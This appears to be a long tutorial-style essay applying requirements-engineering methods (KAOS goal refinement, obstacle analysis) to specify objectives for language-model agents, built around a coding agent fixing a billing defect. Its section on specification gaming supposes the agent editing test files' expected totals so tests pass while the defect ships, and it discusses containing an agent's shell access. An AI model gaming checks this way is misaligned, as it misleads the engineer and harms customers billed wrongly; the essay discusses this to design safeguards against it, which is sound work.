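# Using goal refinement and obstacle analysis to specify objectives for language-model agents

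## Language-model agents, goals, assumptions and obstacles

Requirements engineering is the branch of software engineering that deals with what a system should bring about in the world and what its software must do to achieve that. Goal refinement and obstacle analysis are two of its methods. In goal refinement, an analyst breaks a broad goal into narrower subgoals and explicit assumptions about the world until one person, device or program can be responsible for each one. The analyst then uses obstacle analysis to work out what could make any of them fail. Together, the two methods produce a goal model, a graph of goals, subgoals, assumptions, obstacles and the parties responsible for them.

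The methods were developed for systems such as ambulance dispatching and meeting scheduling, where programmers write the software's behaviour line by line. A language-model agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps, which it chooses itself, by calling tools that read or change things outside it. The principal, the person or organisation the agent acts for, usually sets the task in a paragraph of instructions. Can the principal instead write the objective of such an open-ended agent as a structure of subgoals, assumptions and foreseen failures, and does the agent then do more of what the principal wanted?

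### What an agent's objective consists of

A language model only produces text. To turn it into an agent, a developer wraps it in a program that gives it the task and a description of the available tools. The program runs every tool call in the model's output, adds the result to the text and has the model continue. The loop ends when the model stops calling tools or the program reaches a limit on time or cost.

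A language-model agent's objective is spread across the system prompt, the user request, the tool permissions and the success check, if there is one. Whoever deploys the agent writes the system prompt, which stays the same from task to task. The user request describes the current task. Tool permissions determine what the agent can read and change, regardless of what the prompt or request says. A person or program uses the success check to decide whether the agent has finished. Different people often write these four parts at different times, and nothing ensures that they agree.

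Consider a coding agent at a company that runs a billing service. Some of the service's tests fail: they compare the invoice totals that the code computes with expected totals, and the two differ. The engineer in charge of the release, who is the principal here, types one sentence: get the billing service's failing tests passing before tonight's release. The agent has these tools:

- the repository, where it can read and edit every file, the test files included;
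- a test runner, which executes the tests and returns a list of passes and failures;
- a shell, through which it can run any command that its account on the development machine allows;
- the issue tracker, where it can read bug reports and add comments.

The system prompt holds a few house rules on coding style, and the success check is a test run without failures. But the engineer wants the defect fixed so that customers get correct invoices after the release. She did not write that down, because a colleague would not have needed to be told, and none of the four pieces contains it.

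### The domain, the specification and the requirement

Requirements engineers have long recognized the gap between a passing test run and a correct invoice, and they have a standard notation for it. Pamela Zave recalls that she and the software engineer Michael Jackson felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they had understood more basic issues, including what requirements mean. Starting from Jackson's ideas, they wrote a first paper in 1992 and presented a mature version of the framework in 1997 in "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering". In Zave's summary of the 1997 paper, the environment "is the only thing" when it comes to requirements.

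The environment is the part of the real world that matters to the project, and the machine is the computer system that someone will build and connect to it. The framework distinguishes three kinds of statement, whose definitions the University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course page, takes from the 1997 paper. Domain knowledge, D, describes the environment as it is without the machine or in spite of it. The requirement, R, expresses what the customer would like to hold. The specification, S, also expresses a wish, but one that an implementer can build directly and that helps to satisfy R. Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, write the relation among the three as

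D, S ⊨ R

where ⊨ stands for "entails". In words: if the domain is the way D describes it, and the machine behaves as S prescribes, then R holds in the world. A machine that follows S to the letter comes with no guarantee of R if the description of the domain is false.

The lift example in *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) shows why D is needed. Passengers want the car to come to their floor, but the control software only switches a motor and reads sensors. The sensor at a floor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below that floor, and the car travels another 8 inches after the motor stops. Software that cuts the motor as soon as the sensor comes on therefore leaves the car a quarter of an inch below the floor. Without these two facts about the equipment, nobody could tell whether the software is right.

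Jackson, who writes E for D, insists that R must follow from the two descriptions with no further knowledge of the environment. Any fact the argument relies on must therefore be stated in D, where people can question it. Axel van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* gives an example of what can happen when nobody questions such a fact. The braking logic of the Airbus A320 may have relied on the property that an aeroplane's wheels turn if and only if it is moving along the runway. On a wet runway, the tyres can ride on a film of water, so the plane moves without its wheels turning. Van Lamsweerde suggests that this false property might explain a serious incident during a landing at Warsaw.

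The billing task has the same structure. R is that invoices carry the right totals after the release. S, taken from the engineer's request, is that the agent makes the failing tests pass. Getting from S to R relies on an unstated assumption that the tests pass exactly when the code computes the right totals. This assumption is less reliable than the one about the wheels. Jackson reserves E for conditions that hold irrespective of the machine's behaviour, and an agent with write access to the test files can make the assumption false. As long as the agent has that access, the assumption does not belong in D.

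A second difference from the classical setting is that an instruction to fix a defect is a requirement, not a specification. Jackson's specifications reduce, in principle, to rules of the form "whenever c is true cause e to occur within time t", plus rules that forbid an event under some condition, and a programmer can implement them without knowing anything about lifts. An agent told to fix a defect has to supply the missing domain knowledge from its training and from whatever it reads in the repository. This is much of what makes these agents useful, but it also means that the principal cannot inspect part of the domain knowledge D.

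Bennaceur and colleagues describe a similar problem for machine-learning systems in general, where developers train the specification S from data and often leave the domain assumptions D implicit. They searched a driving simulator for scenes in which an automated braking system failed, and found, for instance, that it failed on child pedestrians who appeared small. They treat a failure as evidence that the domain assumptions are incomplete, that the requirements are vague or unrealistic, or that the specification is inadequate. The same diagnosis also applies to language-model agents. If wrong invoices go out after a clean test run, the engineer can ask whether the tests missed a case, whether her request was too vague, or whether the success check was too weak.

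### Five terms

KAOS, the goal-modelling method that van Lamsweerde and colleagues developed largely at Louvain in Belgium, keeps Jackson's relation but uses different terms for its parts. It calls Jackson's requirements goals and uses "requirement" for a lowest-level goal that the software alone is responsible for, which belongs with Jackson's S. It divides D into assumptions and domain properties. "Agent" has a broader meaning than in current AI usage and covers people, devices and programs, so the language-model agent is one of several agents in the billing example.

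| Term | Informal meaning | In the billing example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A statement of what should hold in the world, for the agent, people and other systems to satisfy together | Invoices carry the right totals after tonight's release |
| Requirement | A lowest-level goal for which the language-model agent alone answers | The agent corrects the code that computes the totals |
| Assumption | A lowest-level goal for which someone or something in the environment answers, and which the specification cannot enforce | The release team ships the corrected version |
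| Domain property | A fact about the environment that holds whatever the agent does | A test that no longer exists cannot fail |
| Obstacle | A possible condition that, given the domain properties, makes a goal, requirement or assumption fail | The release team builds from a copy that predates the correction |

The distinction between assumptions and domain properties matters in practice because the analyst can act on an assumption. The engineer can call the release team or give them a written procedure, but cannot change the fact that a missing test cannot fail. Among assumptions, van Lamsweerde's later paper distinguishes expectations, which prescribe what people or devices should do, from domain hypotheses, which describe the surroundings and may stop being true.

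An event counts as an obstacle only if it is possible in the domain. Van Lamsweerde gives the example of a controller that releases a car's handbrake when the motor speeds up, on the assumption that this happens only when the driver wants to start driving. But switching on the air conditioner also speeds up the motor, so on a hot day the brake can release when the driver does not want to go anywhere, even though the software is correct.

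### Where the methods came from

Goal refinement in the KAOS style goes back to a 1993 paper by Anne Dardenne, van Lamsweerde and Stephen Fickas, and to a catalogue of reusable refinement patterns that Robert Darimont and van Lamsweerde published in 1996. Colin Potts introduced obstacles in 1995 as the counterpart of goals. He found them informally, by walking through scenarios in which people and software interact, and did not study how to respond to them. Van Lamsweerde and Emmanuel Letier formalised obstacles in logic in a 1998 conference paper. Their much expanded version from 2000, *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, gives methods for generating obstacles from a goal and for responding to them. It reports that their techniques produced all 17 obstacles Potts had found for a meeting scheduler and about a dozen more, though this is van Lamsweerde and Letier's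 own count on one small benchmark.

Obstacle analysis starts from the observation that first drafts of goals and assumptions are too ideal. An editor who sets the goal that reviewers return their reviews in four weeks has overlooked lost requests, reviewers who have the deadline wrong and files that will not open. The analysis is done early because, by the time programmers write exception handlers, somebody has already fixed the boundary between the software and its surroundings. An analyst who finds an obstacle while the goals are still being written can move that boundary, for example by giving a task to a person instead of the software. Similarly, before the agent starts, the billing engineer can take away its write access to the tests or ask a colleague to confirm the expected totals.

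### Specification gaming, mistakes and misgeneralised goals

Jackson separates two kinds of failure in computer-based systems. In the first, the programmers made an error, as with the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine. In the second, the software satisfies its specification but produces results nobody intended. Specification gaming is a version of the second kind, in which the agent satisfies the stated objective, or the check on it, while defeating what the principal wanted. Suppose the billing agent replaces the expected totals in the test files with the wrong totals that the code produces. Every test then passes, which satisfies the literal request, but the code is released with the defect.

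An ordinary mistake can produce the same clean test run. Suppose the agent misunderstands the rounding rule for one currency and writes a patch that is wrong for invoices the tests do not cover. The agent was trying to fix the defect, and a correct account of the rule would have led to a different patch. No such missing fact explains the edited totals. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, draw a related distinction based on knowledge. They define a mistake as harm that the system causes without realising it, and misalignment as harm that it knowingly causes against the developer's intent. They concede that this requires a very expansive notion of knowing. The definition of gaming avoids the difficulty because it concerns the relation between what the agent did and what the principal asked for and wanted, so gaming need not involve knowledge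 in any strong sense.

The difference affects the choice of remedy. Shah and colleagues expect standard safety engineering, including testing, to drastically reduce the risk from mistakes. More tests would probably have caught the rounding error, but they do little against an agent that can edit them.

Goal misgeneralisation starts earlier, in training. Even when the training objective is right, a model can learn a goal that matches the intended one in every training situation but differs from it in new ones. If passing tests and repaired defects always occurred together during training, the model may have learned to pursue passing tests. The engineer could then write a flawless specification, telling the agent to repair the code and leave the test files alone, and the agent might still make the tests pass by some other means. In terms of D, S ⊨ R, an agent that games the engineer's original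 request satisfies an S that is too weak to yield R, whereas an agent with a misgeneralised goal may fail to satisfy S, however well she wrote it.

A single set of edited totals fits either explanation. Rerunning the task under a repaired specification can help distinguish them. The edits should stop if the wording caused them. If they continue despite an explicit instruction, rewriting the objective again is unlikely to stop them, but tighter permissions and a check the agent cannot access would still limit the damage.

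## Refining a principal's goal into subgoals and assumptions

The engineer wants correct invoices but asked only for passing tests. In goal refinement, she writes down both goals and the assumptions under which passing tests would lead to correct invoices.

### Asking HOW and WHY

An analyst asks HOW about a goal to find its subgoals, and WHY to find the goal above it. Van Lamsweerde stresses in *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* (2001) that an analyst can start by asking WHY about any existing low-level instruction, so the method is not inherently top-down.

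His main example is the train control system of the San Francisco Bay Area. One goal in the project's source document was that trains never enter a closed gate. Asking WHY led to the parent goal that a train must never be on a track switch in the wrong position. Keeping trains out of closed gates achieves this only if the gate stays closed whenever the switch is in the wrong position. The analysts found this separate goal only after moving up to the parent goal and then back down to its subgoals.

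The same thing happens with the billing request. Asking why the tests should pass reveals the engineer's assumption that passing tests mean the defect is gone. Asking why that matters tonight reveals her goal that invoices carry the right totals after the release. Asking how to achieve that goal gives two subgoals, of which her request covers only the first: somebody fixes the defect in time, and the release team ships the corrected version.

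The WHY questions stop at the boundary of the subject matter. Correct invoices also help the company survive, but that goal is of little use for this task. The HOW questions stop when a single party can be responsible for a leaf goal. The agent will probably reproduce the failure, find the faulty code and patch it, but the goal model doesn't need to list these steps because one party does all three. A refinement therefore leaves the agent free to choose its own plan.

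### Temporal patterns

KAOS sorts goals by how they constrain behaviour over time, and an analyst can write each pattern as a formula in temporal logic. Van Lamsweerde and Letier interpret these formulas over histories, where a history is a sequence of states of the whole system, people included. The notation is small:

- P ⇒ Q: at every moment, if P holds, then Q holds at that same moment;
- ◊T: T holds now or at some later moment;
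- ◊≤d T: T holds at some moment within the time d from now;
- ¬T: T does not hold;
- T W N: T keeps holding unless N comes to hold, and for ever if N never does.

In the patterns, C stands for a current condition, T for a target and N for a new condition that ends the obligation.

| Pattern | Formula | Example from the billing task |
|---|---|---|
| Achieve | C ⇒ ◊T | Somebody eventually fixes every reported defect |
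| Cease | C ⇒ ◊¬T | After the release, the agent's write access ends |
| Maintain | C ⇒ T, or C ⇒ T W N | A closed bug report stays closed unless somebody reopens it |
| Avoid | C ⇒ ¬T, or C ⇒ ¬T W N | While the agent works, it changes nothing outside the repository |

Most practical Achieve goals need a deadline. In van Lamsweerde and Letier's ambulance example, a call about an incident must lead, within three minutes, to the mobilisation of an ambulance that was available and no more than eleven minutes from the scene. Suppose that the bug report reaches the billing engineer at ten in the morning and that the release goes out at six. Her goal is then

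G: DefectReported ⇒ ◊≤8h DefectFixed

The formula means that whenever a defect is reported, it is fixed at some moment within the next eight hours. One such moment is enough to satisfy the formula. If the agent repairs the code at three o'clock and a colleague's merge brings the defect back at five, G still holds even though the invoices are wrong. To rule this out, the engineer also needs a Maintain goal, DefectFixed ⇒ DefectFixed W Released. This requirement is easy to miss in an English sentence, where "fixed" suggests "and stays fixed".

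Formal logic is optional in KAOS. An analyst can use the words Achieve, Maintain and Avoid as labels on ordinary sentences and use formal logic only for the critical parts.

### What an AND-refinement has to satisfy

An AND-refinement replaces a goal by a set of subgoals that are jointly sufficient for it. Writing Dom for the known domain properties, a sound refinement of G into G1, …, Gn meets three conditions:

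1. The subgoals entail the parent: {G1, …, Gn, Dom} ⊨ G.
2. They are consistent: {G1, …, Gn, Dom} ⊭ false. Contradictory subgoals entail everything, so without this condition they would pass the entailment test for any parent at all.
3. None is redundant: if the analyst removes any one of them, the rest no longer entail G.

The engineer's request, with the deadline added, becomes the agent's requirement. What she left unsaid becomes an assumption:

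R1: DefectReported ⇒ ◊≤8h TestsPass

A1: TestsPass ⇒ DefectFixed

R1 and A1 entail G. Suppose a defect is reported in any history where both hold. By R1, the tests pass at some moment within the next eight hours. By A1, the defect is fixed whenever the tests pass, so it is fixed within eight hours, as G requires.

R1 alone does not entail G. Consider a history in which the report comes in at ten, the tests pass from noon onwards, and the code goes on computing the wrong totals. R1 holds throughout and G fails. Such a history is possible if, for example, the tests miss the faulty case or somebody has changed them. A1 alone is not enough either, since it holds trivially in a history where the tests never pass. So neither statement is redundant. They are also consistent, because an ordinary successful repair satisfies both. (A history in which nobody ever reports a defect satisfies them too,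 but it tells the engineer nothing. The useful check is whether they can hold together once a defect is on the table.)

Van Lamsweerde also gives a looser test for individual requirements, which counts a requirement as pertinent if the proof of at least one goal uses it. The proof of G does not use the coding-style rules in the agent's system prompt, so those rules either serve another goal, such as code that colleagues can maintain, or are unnecessary.

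### Milestones, cases and alternatives

Analysts rarely construct these proofs from scratch. Darimont and van Lamsweerde proved a catalogue of refinement patterns once, so an analyst only has to match a refinement against a pattern. The milestone pattern, one of the most frequently used, refines P ⇒ ◊Q into P ⇒ ◊R and R ⇒ ◊Q, where R is an intermediate state. With deadlines, if R follows P within d1 and Q follows R within d2, then Q follows P within d1 + d2. R1 and A1 fit this pattern, with TestsPass as the milestone and no delay in the second step.

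A goal can also have several alternative refinements, any one of which suffices. This is an OR-refinement. The engineer might bring in a colleague who knows the billing rules:

- the agent: DefectReported ⇒ ◊≤5h PatchProposed;
- the colleague: PatchProposed ⇒ ◊≤3h PatchVerified, where verifying means recalculating the affected invoices by hand and correcting the patch if they differ;
- the colleague again: PatchVerified ⇒ DefectFixed.

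These also entail G, because five hours plus three is eight. They no longer depend on the tests, but they take up part of a colleague's afternoon and leave the agent less time. In 2001, van Lamsweerde described choosing between alternatives as largely an open problem, and suggested comparing them on goals that can be satisfied to varying degrees, such as cost and reliability.

Patterns also help an analyst to notice what is missing. The case pattern refines P ⇒ ◊Q into three subgoals:

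- P ∧ R ⇒ ◊Q: when P and R hold together, Q follows;
- P ⇒ ◊R: R comes about after P;
- P ⇒ P W Q: P persists until Q.

People tend to forget the last of these. In van Lamsweerde's example, the goal is for a train to move on to the next block of track. The train moves on if the signal is at "go", and the signal will eventually be at "go", but these don't guarantee the goal unless the train also waits in its block until it moves on. Otherwise, there may be no moment when the train is there and the signal is at "go".

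A coding agent's subgoals can have this gap. Suppose the agent prepares a patch, asks the engineer to approve it, and merges it after approval. Let P be "the patch is ready", R "the engineer has approved" and Q "the patch is merged". The missing subgoal is that the patch stays unchanged until the merge. If the agent keeps improving the patch while it waits for approval, it will merge changes the engineer has not seen.

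### An Avoid goal for everything else

G concerns the defect and nothing else. An agent with a shell could satisfy G and, along the way, delete a colleague's files or restart a server that other teams depend on. The engineer adds a second requirement for the agent:

R2: AgentWorking ⇒ ¬ChangeOutsideRepository

Comments in the issue tracker do not count as changes here, because writing them is part of the job. R2 does not help prove G, so it would be redundant in G's refinement. It needs its own parent goal, which we can find by asking a WHY question about R2. That goal is that the other teams' systems keep working while the agent repairs this one.

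Yu (2026), in *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited*, refines a similar goal for agents in general. He uses i\*, a goal-modelling language that records how much a task helps or hurts a goal and does not require subgoals to entail their parent. He divides the goal of containing the agent's actions into enforcing limits on the file system, filtering the commands the agent may run, and restricting network access. He also marks the whole goal as hurting the agent's capability. In KAOS, the three subgoals would entail R2 only with the further domain property that the agent has no other way to change anything. Yu's case study examined how these concerns are spread over an agent framework's source code, so it does not show whether agents stay within the limits.

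Goals with different parents can still conflict. Suppose the defect lies in a shared rounding library outside the repository, and only the agent is available to change it before six. G and R2 are compatible in general, but they cannot both be satisfied in this situation. The KAOS term for such a situation is a boundary condition for a conflict. A standard response is to weaken one goal for exactly that condition, for example by permitting a change to the library once its owner has agreed. The analyst has to look for these conflicts at the level of G, because R1 and R2 remain compatible even here, since the tests are inside the repository.

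### Who can answer for a goal

Letier and van Lamsweerde, in *Agent-Based Tactics for Goal-Oriented Requirements Elaboration*, call assigning goals to parties a critical decision. The basic rule is that a party can take on a goal only if it can monitor and control the quantities in it. A goal of the form P ⇒ Q is unrealisable for a party that cannot observe whether P holds or cannot bring about Q.

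Van Lamsweerde and Letier (2003), in *From Object Orientation to Goal Orientation*, show what an analyst does with an unrealisable goal. Their system is the safety software of a nuclear power plant, which must send a signal to start emergency injection when the water pressure is low, except while the plant is starting up or cooling down normally. The software can read the pressure but has no way to observe which phase the plant is in. So they introduce a new quantity that it can observe, Overridden, and split the goal in two:

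- the software sends the signal exactly when the pressure is low and Overridden is false;
- Overridden is true exactly when the plant is starting up or cooling down.

They call the second one an accuracy goal because it requires the substitute to match the real thing. The software cannot satisfy it alone, so they give the human operator two buttons. The operator must press them at the right moments, and the software must set Overridden accordingly. The proof of the original goal then depends on the operator as well as the software.

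R1 and A1 both arise because the agent may be unable to observe DefectFixed, which means that the totals the code computes agree with what customers owe. The agent can run the code and see its totals, but if the contracts are in a system it cannot read, G is unrealisable for the agent. A requirement to correct the code that computes the totals is also unrealisable, because the agent controls the code but cannot observe what the correct totals are. TestsPass is used as a substitute because the agent can monitor it through the test runner and control it by editing files. A1 is the half of the accuracy goal that G needs. The other half, DefectFixed ⇒ TestsPass, matters to the agent because, if it is false, a correct repair may leave a test failing.

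Assumption A1 also needs an owner, most naturally the team that maintains the tests. If no such team exists, the engineer learns of this problem before the agent starts.

In the nuclear example, the designers also decide which quantities the software controls. The billing agent's shell lets it control anything its account can reach, which is far more than R1 requires, and nobody has listed what that includes. R2 therefore matters more here than it would for conventional software.

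### Assigning a goal to a stochastic agent

In KAOS, a party responsible for a goal is committed to performing its operations only under the conditions that the goal sets. *Interaction-Oriented Software Engineering* (2012) objects that this commitment is simply a constraint that somebody designs into the party and has nothing to do with responsibility between people. That is a fair description of conventional software, and arguably no great loss there, but even "constraint" is too strong for a language-model agent. The engineer can put R1 into the prompt, but the model may comply in one run and not in the next, and she cannot hold it to a promise as she could a colleague. Assigning R1 to the agent therefore amounts only to predicting how often the agent will satisfy it.

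Alrajeh, Nowack and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Dependent Goal Modeling for ML-Enabled Law Enforcement Systems*, met this problem when they used KAOS to design a system that helps British investigators to prioritise suspects in online child sexual abuse cases. Of the 30 leaf goals they took into scope, they gave 15 to machine-learning models, 13 to conventional software and two to investigators. They found that three of KAOS's assumptions broke down for the models:

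- Monitorability became conditional. A model works from text, so it can monitor something only if the text contains enough evidence of it and the model recognises that evidence reliably.
- Realisability became probabilistic. The team could not prove that a model met its goal, and measured it against thresholds instead, such as a precision of at least 0.75 (the share of flagged passages that really show the feature) and a recall of at least 0.85 (the share of such passages that the model flags).
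- Assignment became provisional. When a model performed poorly, the team gave the goal to a different model, to ordinary software or to a person.

With only 72 labelled examples of one feature, a fine-tuned language model reached a precision of 0.62 and a learner based on logical rules reached 0.83.

All three apply to the billing agent. Its only evidence for DefectReported is a bug report that somebody wrote in a hurry. The report may leave out the affected currency, or the agent may overlook it. The thresholds are harder to carry over because Alrajeh and colleagues had almost 200,000 coded examples, while tonight's defect occurs once. The engineer would have to estimate the agent's reliability from runs on older defects whose correct repair she knows, and assume that tonight's defect resembles them.

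For their braking system, Bennaceur and colleagues refine the goal of safe pedestrian crossing into a detection goal for a learned component and a braking goal for the controller. They add that the crossing must be visible and class this as a domain property, but thick fog makes it false, so in KAOS terms it behaves like an assumption.

If reliability is a matter of degree, goals can be too. *Experiential probabilistic assessment of cloud services* (2020), which builds on work by Antoine Cailliau and van Lamsweerde, treats a probabilistic goal as satisfied when its estimated probability of satisfaction reaches the level the analyst requires. Suppose that the engineer wants G to hold with a probability of 0.95, that the agent satisfies R1 in 90% of runs on comparable defects, and that A1 holds in 95% of them. The chance that at least one of the two fails is at most 0.10 + 0.05, so G holds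 with a probability of at least 0.85, which is not enough to guarantee the 0.95 she wants. Multiplying 0.90 by 0.95 gives 0.855, but only if the two failures are independent, and she cannot assume that when the agent can edit the tests.

In *Regret Dominates Surprise*, Almohammadi, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) claim to fill two of the gaps, which they call conditional monitorability and probabilistic responsibility assignment (for the second, Alrajeh and colleagues wrote of repeated reassignment). Their mechanism computes a risk score from interaction logs, using how often the agent has prompted the user, how slowly or reluctantly the user responds, and how much trust is left. If the score is below one threshold, the agent carries on. Above it, the agent has to choose more cautious tactics, and above a higher, critical threshold, a person takes over.

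The evidence for the mechanism is thin. It comes from simulations on synthetic data and from applying the score afterwards to recorded answers to 208 harmful requests. In the test on recorded answers, the score raised the share of requests that Claude Haiku 4.5 refused from 84.1% to 90.9%, but it changed almost nothing for five of the seven models. That test also used the term for slow responses to hold a severity weight for each category of harm, so the term no longer measured anything about a user. The score also doesn't estimate how likely an agent is to satisfy its requirement. The mechanism does offer a rule, written in advance, for when responsibility passes from the agent to a person, and a goal model for a stochastic agent needs such rules.

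Another KAOS heuristic for choosing a party is to avoid assigning a goal to one that wishes for other goals in conflict with it. An analyst can ask people what they want, or guess from their jobs. It is much harder to establish what a language model learned to pursue in training, and a developer mostly has to infer this from the model's behaviour.

### What refinement adds to a prompt, and what it costs

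Refinement turns the one-sentence billing request into G, R1, A1 and R2, the Maintain goal that keeps the defect fixed until the release, and the release team's share of the work. A careful prompt could contain most of the same words, but it is addressed to the agent, so it has no natural place for A1 or the release team's duties, which the agent cannot enforce. The goal model shows both and gives each an owner whom the engineer can ask. It also links each instruction to its reason, which is the goal above it. If the release moves to tomorrow, for example, the engineer can see from G where the eight hours came from and what may replace them.

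Goal refinement mainly requires human time. Alrajeh and colleagues interviewed eleven investigators, and two researchers then independently derived goals from the notes. They matched on 429 goals and had to discuss another 474. Their agreement on the first three interviews was only moderate, partly because they were still settling terminology. They ended up with 557 distinct goals, including 203 assumptions about the environment, from which the team drew the 30 requirements it worked on. Formal logic requires further effort, and van Lamsweerde acknowledges that more formal specifications are also harder for non-experts to use. A proof also depends on what its predicates mean, and a predicate such as DefectFixed looks more exact in a formula than it is.

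A coding task needs much less refinement than the police project did. This one took half a dozen statements, and several of them will still apply after tonight's bug is fixed. A1 is about the test suite and R2 is about the agent's environment, so the engineer can write them once for the repository and reuse them with every bug report. For a one-off task whose results she can inspect in a minute and undo with one command, she would probably do better to skip the refinement, type her one-sentence request and check the result.

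## Deriving obstacles and choosing responses to them

The proof in the billing example shows that the defect gets fixed in time if R1 and A1 hold, but not that they will hold. The engineer therefore looks for obstacles to each leaf and changes the model wherever one is likely or serious enough to matter. She uses van Lamsweerde and Letier's formal definition of an obstacle, which the Louvain group kept in later papers. In *Obstacle Analysis in Requirements Engineering*, Letier and van Lamsweerde (2025) looked back on the method 25 years after their 2000 paper.

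### Two conditions for an obstacle

A condition O is an obstacle to a goal G, given the known domain properties Dom, if it meets two conditions:

1. Obstruction: {O, Dom} ⊨ ¬G. If O occurs in a world that Dom describes correctly, then G fails.
2. Consistency: {O, Dom} ⊭ false. O does not contradict Dom, so it could actually occur.

As in a refinement, the consistency condition rules out contradictions. Without it, every impossibility would be an obstacle to every goal. Van Lamsweerde and Letier give the example of a device that must raise an alarm whenever it is running and the pressure is too low. An analyst might propose as an obstacle that the device is running at low pressure while it starts up, and that the alarm stays silent during start-up. This would violate the goal, but the device cannot be running and starting up at the same time, so any requirement for this case would be wasted.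 In the billing task, "a deleted test keeps failing" would likewise obstruct R1, but a test that no longer exists cannot fail.

O is consistent with Dom if it occurs in at least one possible sequence of events, so the analyst can check a candidate obstacle by describing a scenario in which it happens. If a domain expert explains that the scenario is impossible, the expert has supplied a domain property missing from Dom, and the analyst should add it there instead of adding a requirement.

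Van Lamsweerde and Letier recommend looking for obstacles to leaf goals, since people find it easier to refine what they want than what they don't want. Obstacles to leaf goals are also more specific than obstacles to higher-level goals. However, a leaf can fail without its parent failing. If the test server is down all day and the agent repairs the code anyway, R1 fails and the engineer loses her proof of G and her evidence for it, but G still holds because the invoices are right.

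### Working backwards from a failed goal

For an Achieve goal, an analyst can derive obstacles almost mechanically. Writing □P for "P holds now and at every later moment", the negation of the goal C ⇒ ◊T is

◊(C ∧ □¬T)

In words, at some moment C holds, and from then on T never does. This is already an obstacle if it is possible, but it is too general to suggest a response. The analyst makes it more specific in three steps:

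1. Find a condition N that T requires, which means a domain property of the form T ⇒ N.
2. Turn it around: ¬N ⇒ ¬T. Whenever N is false, T is false too.
3. Replace ¬T by ¬N in the negated goal, which gives ◊(C ∧ □¬N).

The result still obstructs the goal, because T can never hold if N never does. The analyst then checks that the result is consistent with Dom. If it is still too vague, she looks for a condition that N requires and repeats the steps. Choosing a different necessary condition for T leads to a different obstacle. Van Lamsweerde and Letier call this procedure regression.

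One of their examples is a meeting scheduler with the goal that people attend the meetings they know about and can make. Attending requires that the meeting takes place, that its time and place still suit the participant on the day, and that the participant has the right date in mind. Negating these conditions gives three obstacles: somebody postpones the meeting indefinitely, something comes up at the last minute, or the participant has the wrong date in mind.

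Dom need not contain these properties at the start. The analyst can ask the people who know the domain what T requires, which is often easier for them to answer than an open question about what could go wrong.

### Obstacles to R1

R1 has a deadline, so its negation has one too:

◊(DefectReported ∧ □≤8h ¬TestsPass)

The negated goal is that a defect report comes in and the tests do not pass at any time in the next eight hours. Suppose the billing tests run on a shared test server and read sample invoices from a database that requires a password. Passing the tests then has two necessary conditions, TestsPass ⇒ ServerUp and TestsPass ⇒ CredentialAccepted. One step of regression through each condition gives two obstacles. In the first, the server is down for all eight hours, and in the second, the agent's account has no working password during that time.

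The second is quite realistic, because a missing password usually stays missing until somebody notices. An eight-hour outage is less likely, and the engineer is probably more worried about a short one at the wrong time. To derive that, she needs another necessary condition. The tests can pass only while the repository contains a version of the code and tests that would pass, which we can call Ready. Both Ready and ServerUp have to be true at the same moment. Van Lamsweerde and Letier have a proven pattern for a target that consists of two conditions, and it divides the failure into three cases:

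- the server is never up;
- the repository is never ready;
- each is true at some time, but never both together.

In the last case, the server goes down at three and the agent finishes at four. The engineer could easily have missed this case by considering the server and the repository separately.

If a complete test run takes 40 minutes, a clean result by six requires a finished version by 5:20, so the deadline obstacle is that the agent has no finished version by then. The engineer can divide this obstacle further by applying the milestone pattern, this time to the failure. The tests were failing when the report came in, so somebody has to change something before they can pass. Either nobody changes anything in time, perhaps because the agent is waiting for an answer to a question, or somebody does and the tests still fail. The engineer can prevent the first case by answering the agent's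 question.

Other patterns in the catalogue describe less obvious failures. In the starvation pattern, a resource keeps becoming free, but somebody else takes it each time. For example, the test server could be up all day while other teams' runs always get ahead of the agent's. Like the refinement patterns, these patterns have already been proved, so the analyst only has to check that the resulting obstacle could occur.

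### A checklist in place of logic

An analyst can also go through a checklist of common kinds of failure. Van Lamsweerde and Letier's list starts with the information that the responsible party needs. The information may be unavailable or arrive too late, or the party may believe something false. They trace some false beliefs to information that was wrong when provided or has since become outdated. In other cases, the party has forgotten the information, drawn a wrong inference from it, or confused two things, such as objects of the same kind or values in different units.

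The list was written for people and devices, but it fits language-model agents fairly well. A billing agent can work on the wrong one of two bug reports with similar titles, read an amount in cents as an amount in dollars, or rely on a test result from before its last edit.

The entry for unavailable information leads to the fourth obstacle, that nobody has told the agent what the code should do. The tests contain expected totals for a few sample invoices, but the rule that produces them may be in a contract that the agent cannot read. Strictly, this does not obstruct R1, because an agent that does not know the rule can still get the tests to pass, for example by writing code that returns the expected totals for exactly those invoices. The missing rule does obstruct the requirement that the agent correct the code that computes the totals, and so it threatens G. As van Lamsweerde and Letier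 acknowledge, checklists do not guarantee that the obstacles they suggest meet the definition, so it is worth testing each suggestion against the definition before deciding where in the model it belongs.

A weaker definition would count it as an obstacle to R1 as well. In *Risk-driven Engineering of Requirements for Dependable Systems*, van Lamsweerde generalises obstruction to probabilities, so that O obstructs G if G has some chance of failing when O occurs. This suits a stochastic agent, for which hardly any condition makes failure certain. But nearly everything that can go wrong then counts as an obstacle, so the analyst needs to estimate how often each one leads to failure.

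### When a set of obstacles is complete

A set of obstacles O1, …, On to G is domain-complete if

{¬O1, …, ¬On, Dom} ⊨ G

Given what the analyst knows about the domain, G holds if none of the obstacles in the set occurs. An analyst who has such a set can stop looking for more obstacles.

Van Lamsweerde and Letier illustrate this with a simplified version of the runway incident. The goal is that the pilots can use reverse thrust, which slows the plane down, whenever the plane is moving on the runway. As in the braking logic described earlier, the software goes by the wheels, so the goal has two subgoals:

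- Assumption: MovingOnRunway ⇒ WheelsTurning
- Requirement on the software: WheelsTurning ⇒ ReverseThrustEnabled

The assumption fails if at some moment the plane is moving on the runway and its wheels are not turning. To find out how this could happen, the analyst collects conditions that turning wheels require:

- D1: WheelsTurning ⇒ WheelsOut
- D2: WheelsTurning ⇒ ¬WheelsBlocked
- D3: WheelsTurning ⇒ ¬Aquaplaning

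Regression through these properties gives three obstacles. In each, the plane is moving on the runway, but its wheels are not out (O1), its wheels are blocked (O2), or it is aquaplaning (O3). In the aquaplaning case, the software follows its requirement exactly and withholds reverse thrust while the plane is moving at speed.

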